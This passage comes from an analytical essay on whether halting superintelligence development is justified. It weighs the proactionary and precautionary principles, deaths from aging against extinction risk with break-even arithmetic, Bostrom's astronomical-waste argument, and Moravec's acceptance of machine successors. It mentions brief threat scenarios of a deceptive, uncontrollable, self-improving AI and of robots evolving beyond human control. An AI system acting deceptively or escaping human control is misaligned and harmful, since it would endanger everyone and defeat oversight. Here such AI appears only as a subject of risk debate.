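Suppose researchers want to give a new medicine to thirty volunteers. Under the extreme precautionary rule, they could never begin, because they would first need proof of safety that only a trial can supply. Under the Rio version, they could start with low doses, watch for side effects and stop if the volunteers became ill.

More's rules would probably lead to a similar trial, but with more attention to the patients who are waiting. Strict review protects people from badly tested medicines but also keeps good ones from them, a problem the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes as "drug lag." *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* cites the extreme case of the RTS,S malaria vaccine, which spent twenty-three years in clinical trials. The essay attributes six of those years to precautions the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved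 the vaccine.

The proactionary principle works well for drug trials because the harm from an error is limited and researchers can learn from it. A volunteer who dies can't be brought back, but the researchers can stop the trial, compensate the family and avoid giving the drug to anyone else. Max More wrote that being proactive includes "learning by acting", which is largely how medicine works.

### A superintelligence

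The first serious error with a superintelligence may cause human extinction, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake, review the decision or pay restitution. If one new drug in ten fails and researchers withdraw it safely, a hundred attempts yield about ninety useful drugs. But if each experiment in a series carried an independent one-in-ten chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten experiments and almost no chance of surviving a hundred.

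More's rules 6 and 7 give some support for restrictions, because extinction is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, and nobody can adapt to it. But the danger is also hypothetical and uncertain, and in 2000 it was remote, which lowers its priority under rule 6. More said he wanted the measure with the highest expected value, but his proposed way of finding it, putting more certain threats first, can conflict with that goal. For example, a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eighty million deaths, far more than a certain loss of one million.

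The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Early patients provide evidence against a bad drug before millions of people take it. Weaker AI systems can provide some evidence about stronger ones, but the decisive evidence that a superintelligence is uncontrollable might arrive only with the catastrophe. Opponents who have to prove the danger first may be unable to do so in time.

The precautionary principle does not settle the matter either. Its strong form would forbid the project, but it would also forbid most things. Under its weak form, someone still has to show that a halt would be cost-effective, so both of More's objections to Joy still apply, that a halt would fail and that its drawbacks would be too great.

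David Wood, a futurist who shares many of More's hopes, raised with him the objection that some errors cannot be undone. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) distinguished "harm" from "ruin". He thought there was merit in letting local failures happen and learning from them, but he wanted failures that could be global to be met with regulation suited to that scale. He did not ask for an end to AI development.

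More answered in the comments that he had never opposed all precautions. His principle began with a presumption in favour of innovation, but he wanted to hold the creators and users of AI responsible through existing liability law and insurance. He distrusted a central AI regulator because agencies have bad incentives and the industries they oversee tend to capture them, and he cited American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm they do. This is a reasonable concern, but liability is a poor substitute for regulation when the risk is extinction, because no courts would be left to enforce it. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than a company could pay for, so the prospect of a lawsuit would deter the company less than it should.

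The two men also disagreed about how to estimate the risk, which matters because rule 7 requires a significant probability. More had quoted a list of eight conditions that supposedly must all hold before AI causes a catastrophe, among them that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and self-improving. If the conditions were independent and each had even odds, the combined probability would be about 0.4 percent. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, so one should add their probabilities instead of multiplying them. More admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought the list mostly appropriate for the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

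More's strongest reply is that a halt also does irreversible harm. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a January 2026 online debate with Yudkowsky in which he repeated this argument, saying that aging is killing everyone alive and that AGI could help to prevent that. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate, he added that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. People who die during a delay are beyond help, but a government that regretted a halt could lift it for everyone still living, while nobody could reverse an extinction. If a halt did require a world dictatorship, the dictatorship would be a closer parallel to extinction than the delay is.

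In the same debate, Anders Sandberg defended several layers of imperfect safeguards. He said that nuclear weapons require control from above, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check. He suggested that AI might lie somewhere in between. If he is right, some errors with AI would be correctable, and More's rules would cover a larger part of the problem than Yudkowsky allows. Yudkowsky said that their differences were about predictions and "not value differences". More, by contrast, had attributed his quarrel with Joy to both facts and values.

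More has also grown less confident that AI will deliver the benefits soon. Giulio Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More does not expect current kinds of AI to produce superintelligence or solve aging in the immediate future. If More is right, halting these systems would delay the end of aging by less than his argument suggests, but it would also avert less danger.

### The academic critics

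In *Knowing and acting* (2013), Holbrook and Briggle, two philosophers at the University of North Texas, argued that the precautionary and proactionary principles are not really opposites. They placed both on a scale of how much people should know before they act. One end is a caricature of proaction that requires no knowledge, and the other is a caricature of precaution that requires complete knowledge. Hardly anyone holds either view. Holbrook and Briggle said that More makes the principles look opposed only by describing precaution in extreme terms, and that his willingness to restrict probable and severe harms leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

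Holbrook and Briggle also considered the more cynical possibility that people use such principles to disguise decisions they have already made. An environmentalist who fears pollution and an investor who fears lost returns could both call themselves precautionary about hydraulic fracturing and reach opposite conclusions. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, is precautionary about fracturing and proactionary about solar power.

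More rejected relinquishment in 2000 and wrote the proactionary principle four years later, so the principle can't have been his original reason. This gives some support to the view that he wrote it to defend a position he already held. But if that had been his only aim, he would not have needed to include rules that someone could use to justify restricting AI.

In his 2013 text, More answered the charge of caricature by asking how the precautionary principle can guide decisions if nobody takes it literally. The question is fair, but it also applies to his own principle, since someone has to judge which probabilities are "significant" and which restrictions are proportionate.

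The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, who took a legal approach, wanted to sharpen the opposition between the two principles. They argued with Holbrook and Briggle by email in March 2013, and the journal that had published the paper printed the exchange (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*). Fuller thought the dispute was about what human beings are for. He said precautionary people see humans as part of nature, while proactionary people want to move as far as possible from their biological origins and regard humans as "deities in need of more resources". He noted that some proactionary people would accept lasting damage to the Earth and concentrate on settling space.

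Fuller's politics also differed from the libertarianism of many Extropians. As Holbrook and Briggle describe it, he wanted a new kind of welfare state that would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. This might work for a failed medical experiment, but it could not work for extinction, because no state would remain to protect anyone.

Holbrook replied that people who treat a principle as a decision procedure stop judging the particular case, and that Fuller and Lipinska were using a principle to bring a ready-made philosophy into policy. Lipinska denied wanting mechanical rules, but said that every policy puts some vision of the future into practice. Fuller answered that principles have to limit each other and that somebody must decide which comes first. Regulators can presume that fracturing is harmful until its supporters show otherwise, or that it is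 acceptable until its opponents show otherwise.

Fuller seems right that the default matters, and it matters more for superintelligence than for hydraulic fracturing. Regulators can measure pollution at the first few wells and change their minds. If the evidence about a superintelligence comes too late for them to change course, the default may decide the outcome.

Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". They would ask who must reduce the uncertainty, who bears which possible harms, and who will limit the damage. These questions have workable answers for a drug trial, because the volunteers consent and the company can pay for their care. Everyone would bear the risk from a superintelligence, including people who don't want a posthuman life and can't opt out. The freedom to innovate that More defends then conflicts with his own rule that people should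 make their own trade-offs.

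## Deaths from aging as a cost of delay

Behind Max More's phrase "serial extinction" is an argument that other people have put in numbers. Members of the Extropians list were discussing a figure of 150,000 deaths a day as early as 1998. The argument has four premises:

1. About 170,000 people die each day, most of them from aging.
2. A superintelligence that served human interests could prevent most of these deaths.
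3. It would do so soon after it arrived.
4. Delaying a rescue is about as bad as killing the people who die waiting.

If all four claims are true, each day of delay causes about 100,000 deaths, and anyone who asks for a halt has to justify them.

The daily total is about right. The Global Burden of Disease project, in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy* (2025), estimated 60.1 million deaths in 2023, or about 165,000 a day. The United Nations figures for 2026 in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, come to about 175,000 a day.

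How many of these people die from aging depends on the definition. Aubrey de Grey, an aging researcher who took part in More's 2004 summit, counts deaths from causes that rarely kill young adults, according to Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*. In a talk, *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, he said these make up two-thirds of all deaths, or roughly 100,000 a day. His definition is broad because it treats cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's as parts of one process. The share of deaths that it counts is likely to rise as populations grow older. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995.

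### The dragon and the king

The best-known statement of the moral case is Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon eats ten thousand people a day, and over the centuries its appetite grows to a hundred thousand. Nobody can hurt it, so people come to accept it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and his adviser on morality explains that being eaten fulfils human nature. Some engineers work out that a projectile made of a new material could pierce the dragon's scales, but their petition gets lost while the king is busy hunting a tiger. After a public hearing he agrees to pay for the project, and twelve years later the projectile kills the dragon. The king then asks why they started so late, when an earlier start would have saved millions of people.

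The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for aging. Bostrom thought people had grown so used to deaths from aging that they no longer saw them as an emergency. He wrote that if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people than the population of Canada would die as a result, at a rate of about 70 a minute. He wanted to extend healthy life, and said that adding years of sickness would be pointless.

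Bostrom's fable argues for a research programme on aging and does not discuss AI. Such a programme can usually continue after a failure, but nobody could continue after human extinction. In the story, a stray test missile hits a hospital and kills several hundred people, and the engineers carry on with their work.

The king is also more cautious than the moral suggests. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that everything is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, so he tells her to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, about 146 million people would die during a four-year setback. The extra week was therefore worth it if it lowered the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point.

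A common reply to the daily death toll is that emergencies call for care as well as speed, because a hasty mistake does just as much damage when there was good reason to hurry. Bostrom's king seems to agree, since on launch day he refuses to stop the last train, with a thousand people on board, in case the change disturbs the dragon.

### How much safety would justify a year's delay

One can do the king's sum for AI. Suppose the choice is between launching a superintelligence now and launching it a year later, and count only the people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, the delay means about 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by x, it saves x × 8.2 billion lives on average, so it is worth it when

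x > 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0075

This is a reduction of about 0.75 percentage points, which follows from the rule r0 − r1 > d when d is the share of people who die in a year. A one-day delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.002 points, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5.

The calculation slightly overstates the lives lost by waiting, because the 62 million would have survived only if the earlier launch had gone well. If the risk after the delay were 20 percent, the delay would need to have lowered it by about 0.6 percentage points to offset those deaths.

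How demanding a 0.75-point reduction is depends on the initial risk. Someone who estimates that risk at 20 percent needs a year of safety work to remove about 4 percent of the danger, which seems modest. At 1 percent, the year must remove three-quarters of the danger. At half a percent, even removing all of it would not justify the year on this count. People can therefore accept all four premises and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would help.

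The result also changes with the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths are preventable | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
| Only deaths from aging are preventable (two-thirds) | 41 million lives | 0.5 points |
| Other research continues, so cures come only six months later | 31 million lives | 0.4 points |
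| Treatments add 20 healthy years and no more | Equivalent to 21 million lives | 0.25 points |
| Extinction also prevents a thousand years of births | 62 million lives | 0.04 points |

A lag between superintelligence and the cures does not by itself reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. If the cures take ten years, a one-year delay moves them from year ten to year eleven, and about 62 million people still die in that extra year. The people dying today are not among them, because they will die under either policy. The lag matters if other work can shorten it while AI development is stopped. If a year of ordinary medical research brings the cures six months closer, half of the deaths caused by the delay are avoided.

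The length of the new lives matters less than one might expect. In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, Steele (2026) estimates that the average person has a bit over 40 years left. If treatments add 20 years, a person who dies waiting loses those 20, while the average person would lose 60 to extinction. If treatments add a thousand years, the two losses are almost equal, and the reduction in extinction risk needed rises to about 0.73 points. It can't exceed 0.75, however long people hope to live. An open-ended halt is different because everyone now alive might die waiting. For this reason, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

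Counting future people makes the largest difference. At today's birth rate, about 133 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. If their absence counts as a loss, even a very small reduction in risk justifies a year's delay.

### Whether delaying a rescue is like killing

De Grey defended this premise in *Old People Are People Too* (2007), published in the online journal Cato Unbound. He pointed out that courts punish murder with a gun and murder with a booby-trap bomb equally, although the bomb's victim may die much later. He concluded that the time between an act and its effect is also irrelevant when saving lives, since action and inaction are "morally indistinguishable". By this reasoning, failing to work on aging today would be as bad as killing the people who die decades later for lack of a cure.

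The bomb example supports only the claim about time. Both murderers act, so it gives no reason to think that failing to save someone is like killing them. De Grey asserts that the two are alike, but most people would reject this. For example, we don't imprison people for keeping money that could have bought medicine for a stranger.

A government that banned AI research, however, would be stopping other people from attempting a rescue, not just failing to help. That is more like blocking an ambulance than declining to drive one. The complaint is reasonable, but the police may block an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd, because the people in the crowd also have a claim to live. De Grey himself had argued in *Life extension, human rights, and the rational refinement of repugnance* (2005) that healthy people have a right to carry on living.

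The premise can't raise the break-even figure. If killing and letting die are equally bad, deaths from a failed launch count the same as deaths from waiting, and the figure is 0.75 points. If killing is worse, developers who cause extinction do something worse than governments that postpone a cure, so a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify delay.

### Whether the cures would come soon

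The hope that AI would end aging was already part of the Singularity Institute's world. At its 2007 summit the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss asked the audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 PhD scientists working on aging day and night, as Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

The heads of AI companies, who know the technology well but are also selling it, now make similar forecasts. Steele quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and Demis Hassabis, who thinks the end of disease may be possible within a decade or so. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of death "becoming a choice" and expected significant medical advances within 12 to 18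 months.

Alex Zhavoronkov has similar reasons for optimism, since his company, Insilico, uses AI to discover drugs. Yet in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), he called the idea that AI will soon double human lifespans "absolute nonsense". He said no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life. Patients who took Insilico's drug for a lung disease appeared up to six years younger on tests that estimate biological age from proteins in the body, but Zhavoronkov thought it would take a decade to prove that the drug works against aging.

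Part of the problem is that researchers testing a drug against aging have to wait for people to age. A superintelligence might quickly design a better drug and learn to predict the trial results from early signs, but doctors would still need a reason to trust the prediction. Bostrom accepts a similar limit for systems just short of AGI, whose medical discoveries would have to go through long trials and then reach enough people to matter.

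Even a proven cure may not reach the people who need it. In 2023, 4.67 million children died before age five, many of them from diseases doctors already know how to treat. For this reason, a reply to a "mini-rant" about AI and longevity on the Effective Altruism Forum separates the question of whether a superintelligence could stop aging within a few years from the question of whether hardly anyone would then die of aging. The argument from daily deaths holds only if the answer to both is yes.

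### Life extension without superintelligence

The selective halt that Katja Grace suggested depends on biologists being able to make progress against aging with their own methods and narrower AI. Recent results offer some evidence that they can. In April 2026, a doctor in California injected an experimental treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). He was the first participant in the trial (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). ER-100 is a form of cellular reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. By October, three people had received it. It appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026).

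Steele lists other advances against the diseases of later life, including a gene editor that sharply lowers cholesterol and a personalised vaccine that has done well against melanoma. He also explains why medicine doesn't have to cure everything at once. A child of the 1950s might have escaped polio because of a new vaccine, taken statins in middle age, and then lived long enough for a cancer treatment developed in the 2020s. Life expectancy now rises by a couple of months a year. If it ever rises by more than a year each year, people will have reached what de Grey and others call longevity escape velocity.

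None of this required a superintelligence, but it is still a long way from a cure for aging. We can learn little about the heart or the brain from three patients with treated eyes. Kurzweil expects escape velocity by 2032, but *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) describes scientists as far from convinced. Steele mentions several studies that suggest a limit to human life of around 150 years. Medicine seems likely to keep improving during a pause, but it is much less clear that it would defeat aging in time for most people now alive.

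Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial intelligence in life extension*, thought narrower AI was most promising for finding combinations of drugs that slow aging, detecting signs of aging in the body, and fitting treatments to individual patients. They hoped these uses would keep people alive until more advanced AI arrived. A selective halt would have to spare such projects, which may be hard when the same models are used for both medical and general purposes.

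The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes spending the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into superintelligence on longevity research instead. By its estimate, this would increase longevity funding at least a hundredfold and would probably solve the problem of aging faster. Shifting money this way is sensible, but investors fund AI because they expect to sell it for many purposes, and a halt would not by itself send their money to biologists. A hundred times the money also would not produce results a hundred times as fast, since clinical trials and the training of researchers take years.

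Even partial success against aging would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom writes that effective anti-aging therapies, or perhaps just a reliable prospect of them, could push the best date for launching AGI considerably later. In *Alex P's Shortform*, a writer who had spent time among longevity enthusiasts reported that many dismissed worries about AI because they expected it to cure aging. The writer predicted that real progress on aging would make them less opposed to a slowdown.

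### Preserving people until a cure exists

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, a death during a pause need not be permanent. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston makes this case in *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction* (2026), partly in answer to Bostrom. He argues that society would feel less pressure to rush AI if dying people had a plausible way to reach later cures.

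He relies on expert surveys summarised by the Cryonics Society. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 percent chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and the median doctor a 25 percent chance of eventual revival. If the doctors' figure is right and everyone who died were well preserved, the cost of a year's delay would fall by a quarter, and the reduction in risk needed would fall to about 0.56 points.

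Almost nobody signs up for cryonics, so at present it barely changes the number of lives that would be lost to a delay. Good preservation has also turned out to be much harder than the founders of cryonics expected, as Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze*. Cryonics does give its customers a reason to be cautious about AI, because extinction would leave nobody to revive them.

### Whether longer lives would be good

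Some critics doubt that defeating aging would be so beneficial. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, suggested in 2003 that people's commitment to their work and projects may depend on a sense that their lives will be used up. Others imagine that longer lives would mean centuries of frailty. De Grey calls this the Tithonus error, after the man in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth. He replies that frail people are always at high risk of dying, so the only realistic way to postpone death by much is to keep people healthy.

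De Grey seems right about frailty. The worry about commitment is harder to test, but it would have to be very serious to outweigh the diseases that aging brings, and people who tired of life at 200 would still have had the choice. Objections about fairness and priorities are stronger. A speaker in Santa Clara University's *Radical Life Extension* calls longer healthy life very good but lists overselling, unequal access and misplaced priorities among the problems. In a debate that Ginn (2012) reported in *"Moral obligation" or "a disaster for humanity and the planet?"*, the neuroscientist Colin Blakemore called de Grey's proposals "utterly unrealistic" and a distraction from real medical research.

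These objections lower the estimated harm from delay, but not to zero. If only half of those dying from aging ever got the treatments, the reduction in risk needed to justify delay would fall from 0.5 points to 0.25. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggests asking whether preventing any problem that longer lives might cause would justify 100,000 deaths a day. Preventing boredom or overpopulation probably wouldn't, but avoiding a large enough risk of extinction would.

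De Grey also accused defenders of aging of refusing to discuss whether anyone can defeat aging, because they are sure that would be undesirable, and refusing to discuss whether it would be desirable, because they are sure nobody can do it. He compared them to a child in a wardrobe with two doors who hides behind one when somebody opens the other. Some opponents of a halt are open to the same charge. If they are sure that a halt would cause too many deaths, they have little reason to study how one might work, and if they are sure that it could not work, they have little reason to estimate how many deaths it would cause.

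## The value of a large posthuman future

The largest estimates of the harm from delay count people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the nearby galaxies, and how many of those potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. Both numbers were enormous. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, and the standard version of utilitarianism counts the wellbeing of future people in full. Bostrom still concluded that most utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed.

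### Counting the lives

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He then made two estimates of how many people each star could support.

For the higher estimate, he assumed people would live as simulated minds on vast computers powered by stars. One star could power about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. For the lower estimate, he assumed people would remain biological and about ten billion could live around an average star.

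| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | More than 10¹³ |

The last row assumes that a life lasts about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. Bostrom also mentioned a much higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he didn't rely on it because it assumed that people could make good use of all the energy now going to waste. The estimate for simulated minds depends on the controversial assumption that a computer simulation of a person would have experiences. The biological estimate doesn't require that assumption and still gives more than ten trillion lives a second.

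Bostrom explained why his figures don't support speeding up technology with the greatest possible urgency, though he acknowledged that they appear to. They seem to make a very strong case against a halt because, if bringing settlement forward by one second creates ten trillion lives, hardly anything else could do as much good as speeding up technology.

### Why Bostrom did not recommend haste

A delay postpones the settlement of space, but extinction prevents it altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that people could realistically cause last for years or decades. Suppose that the future would last T years and that each year would be equally good. Starting t years late then loses a fraction t/T of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by x gains a fraction x. The two are equal when

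t = x × T

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ten million years is one percent of a future lasting a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. The calculation from daily deaths, which counted only people now alive, required a reduction about 7.5 million times as large.

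The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of our reach every year, but he estimated that each year of delay in expanding into space would lose about one part in five billion of what humanity could achieve. At that rate, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

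Bostrom therefore told standard utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". The blogger Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, summarised Bostrom's paper as an argument for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life.

### People who hope to see it themselves

Bostrom reached a different conclusion for the person-affecting view. If nobody alive in 2003 survived long enough to benefit from space settlement, the six billion people alive that year would each lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

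However, Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people would live to see a posthuman future below about 1 percent, since a singularity or a cure for aging might come within decades. Those who survived might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Whether a small chance of such a life is worth a huge amount depends on whether the benefits keep mattering as they grow. Bostrom noted that extra wealth soon stops making people much better off, giving Bill Gates as an example, but he thought extra years and mental powers might be different.

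If people alive today could benefit from a posthuman future, a person-affecting utilitarian wants humanity to survive and also wants those people to live long enough to benefit. Faster technology would help them live that long, so the utilitarian has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom said that a standard utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. His 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence takes the perspective of people alive today. In *full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls this perspective very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

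### Whether cosmic ambition counted against a halt

Someone who opposed a halt only because it would postpone a vast future, and who didn't mind whether they lived to see it, was probably making a mistake. A thirty-year halt would remove about three parts in a hundred million of a billion-year future, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh that loss.

For people who valued a large posthuman future, the fear that a ban would backfire was a better reason to oppose one than the delay it would cause, since even a thousandth of a percentage point of extra risk would matter more. They might also have opposed a halt because they expected AI to reduce other dangers. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable, partly because it could help protect humanity against nanotechnology.

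Some transhumanists may still have made the mistake of concluding from the size of the future alone that every second counted, since Joy's essay appeared three years before Bostrom's article. Others disliked Bostrom's caution. Steve Fuller, in an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. His complaint suggests that people with great ambitions for humanity can also have a taste for risk, which the arithmetic does not account for.

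### Machine successors

Some people also thought machines would be worthy heirs even if humans did not survive. Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 that machines would mature into "something transcending everything we know" and that we could take pride in them as our descendants (recounted in Wright 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). In a 1995 *Wired* interview (Platt, *Superhumanism*), he said this might involve robots working in space that evolve beyond human control and eventually want to use the Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he denied that this would be a demise, because he regarded robots as a continuation of us. He compared their arrival to children replacing their parents, and expected them to recreate us in simulations out of interest in their own origins.

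Moravec's version of cosmic ambition, unlike Bostrom's, counted against a halt. If human extinction is considered a success as long as machines flourish afterwards, a halt would remove very little danger, so even a slight harm from delay is enough reason to reject it.

Moravec also thought that nobody could stop the process. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said most of us would starve if technology went backwards. Platt wondered whether Moravec's wish to become more than human had come before his proof that it was a good idea. The same question applies to the transhumanists' disbelief in a halt. Moravec didn't really answer it. He said he had been obsessively committed to robots since long before his career began, and joked that his endorphin levels might have been set wrongly in childhood.

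Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Moravec at 77, reports that he still expects humans to give way to AI and sees no evil in it, although he accepts that the succession could end in conflict. He had expected engineers to program each ability of an advanced AI, but modern neural networks learn theirs from data, which he thinks makes them even harder to control.

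In the 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis called people who would accept the danger "Cosmists". They want to build "artilects", godlike machines trillions of trillions of times as capable as a human. Their opponents, the "Terrans", want to prevent this, while "Cyborgs" hope to become artilects themselves. De Garis predicted that the dispute would cause a war later this century that would kill billions of people.

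He listed six arguments for the Cosmists in a deliberately extreme statement of their ideology. Three concern values: human lives are puny beside the cosmos, the project would satisfy religious feelings, and creating a higher form of being is humanity's destiny. The other three concern feasibility, holding that human curiosity, economic interests and military rivalry would make artilects very hard to stop.

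When de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk that they might wipe us out, the votes usually fell between 40 and 60 percent on each side. People who chose to attend such a lecture were not a random sample, and those who voted yes were accepting only a risk of extinction. De Garis called himself highly ambivalent, although he was directing an artificial-brain project at the time.

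Most people who worried about AI risk do not seem to have shared Moravec's view. Vinge told Platt that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, though he meant it as praise. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI to replace us from those who want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres says that many in the transhumanist tradition reject the first view, but considers both dangerous because either would displace our species. The distinction still matters to the question of a halt, since people who hope to become posthuman have to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

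The boundary is not completely sharp. Yudkowsky was fairly indifferent to human survival before he turned to Friendly AI. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential, which allows for machine heirs if their lives would be valuable. Moravec expected robots to keep many of our values, much as children do. People who feared AI were much less confident of this, so they could admire the idea of a worthy successor and still oppose building the one they expected.

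### Objections to the cosmic argument

Many people reject the ethics behind *Astronomical Waste* because they don't think failing to create a happy person is anything like letting one die. Bostrom replied that someone can accept his conclusion without being a utilitarian, as long as they value later lives as much as earlier ones and don't count each life for less because many others exist. People who hold a person-affecting view reject even this, so he answered them separately.

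Others think there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people. Few of us would give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. If value has such a limit, most of Bostrom's extra trillions add little. But a delay also loses less value, because a civilisation that starts late can still come close to the limit, so this objection doesn't restore the case for haste.

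MacAskill and Assadi also object to making the reduction of existential risk the only priority. They imagine a world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but make the future 5 percent worse by locking in authoritarian control. The expected value is 99 percent of a good future without this government and 95 percent with it, so the safer choice is worse. The same could be true of a halt. If a halt lowered the risk from 20 to 15 percent but required institutions that made the future 7 percent worse forever, the expected value would fall from 80 to about 79 percent. MacAskill and Assadi don't oppose delay in general, and they suggest international limits on AI as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate.

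Future lives might also be bad. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, says that humans invent tools faster than they learn to use them wisely, so nobody can assume that later generations will be happy. Bostrom argued that a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. Such a civilisation might not use that ability, which is a further reason to take care over how the future begins.

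A more damaging objection is that humanity may never be safe. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that if the risk of extinction stays high, the future will probably be short. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, humanity's survival through this century would yield, on average, about five centuries' worth of value, including this one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would then be worth only about six years of delay, compared with Bostrom's ten million. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the hope that humanity will survive a dangerous period and then be much safer. Many transhumanists hoped for this, partly because they expected a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity.

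Discounting the future has an even larger effect. If each year of waiting makes a benefit 1 percent less valuable, starting a year late loses about 1 percent of the future's value, however long the future lasts. A one-year halt would then have to reduce the risk by about one percentage point, slightly more than in the calculation from daily deaths. Bostrom thought the waste would still be enormous with some discounting, and he may be right, but a constant rate of even 1 percent undermines his advice about speed.

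Discounting future wellbeing at a fixed annual rate has strange results over long periods. According to Christopher Wink's notes on Ord's book, Ord points out that at 5 percent a year, one should spare a single person a headache in a million years rather than save a billion people from torture in two million. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* nevertheless defends giving less weight to later wellbeing, on grounds that include equality and special duties to particular people. Ord's example is most effective against a fixed annual rate. If our concern faded with distance in time and then levelled off, the distant future would still matter a great deal, and much of Bostrom's argument would still hold.

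Humanity may also be unable to settle space, or may find it already settled by others. This would reduce the number of lives at stake but hardly affect the choice between speed and safety, which depends on how long the future lasts, not how much space it fills. If people stayed on Earth for another 500 million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of five million years.

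### Whether a halt might become permanent

All these comparisons assume that the halt eventually ends. A permanent halt could itself count as an existential catastrophe, and in 2002 Bostrom listed a world government that stops technological progress as one possible example.

Even a fairly small chance that a halt would become permanent could be enough reason to reject it. Suppose again that a halt would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, and that a permanent halt would be as bad as extinction. Attempting a halt would then be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent were below about 6 percent. For someone who cares about the very distant future, this risk is a much better objection to a halt than the years it would waste.

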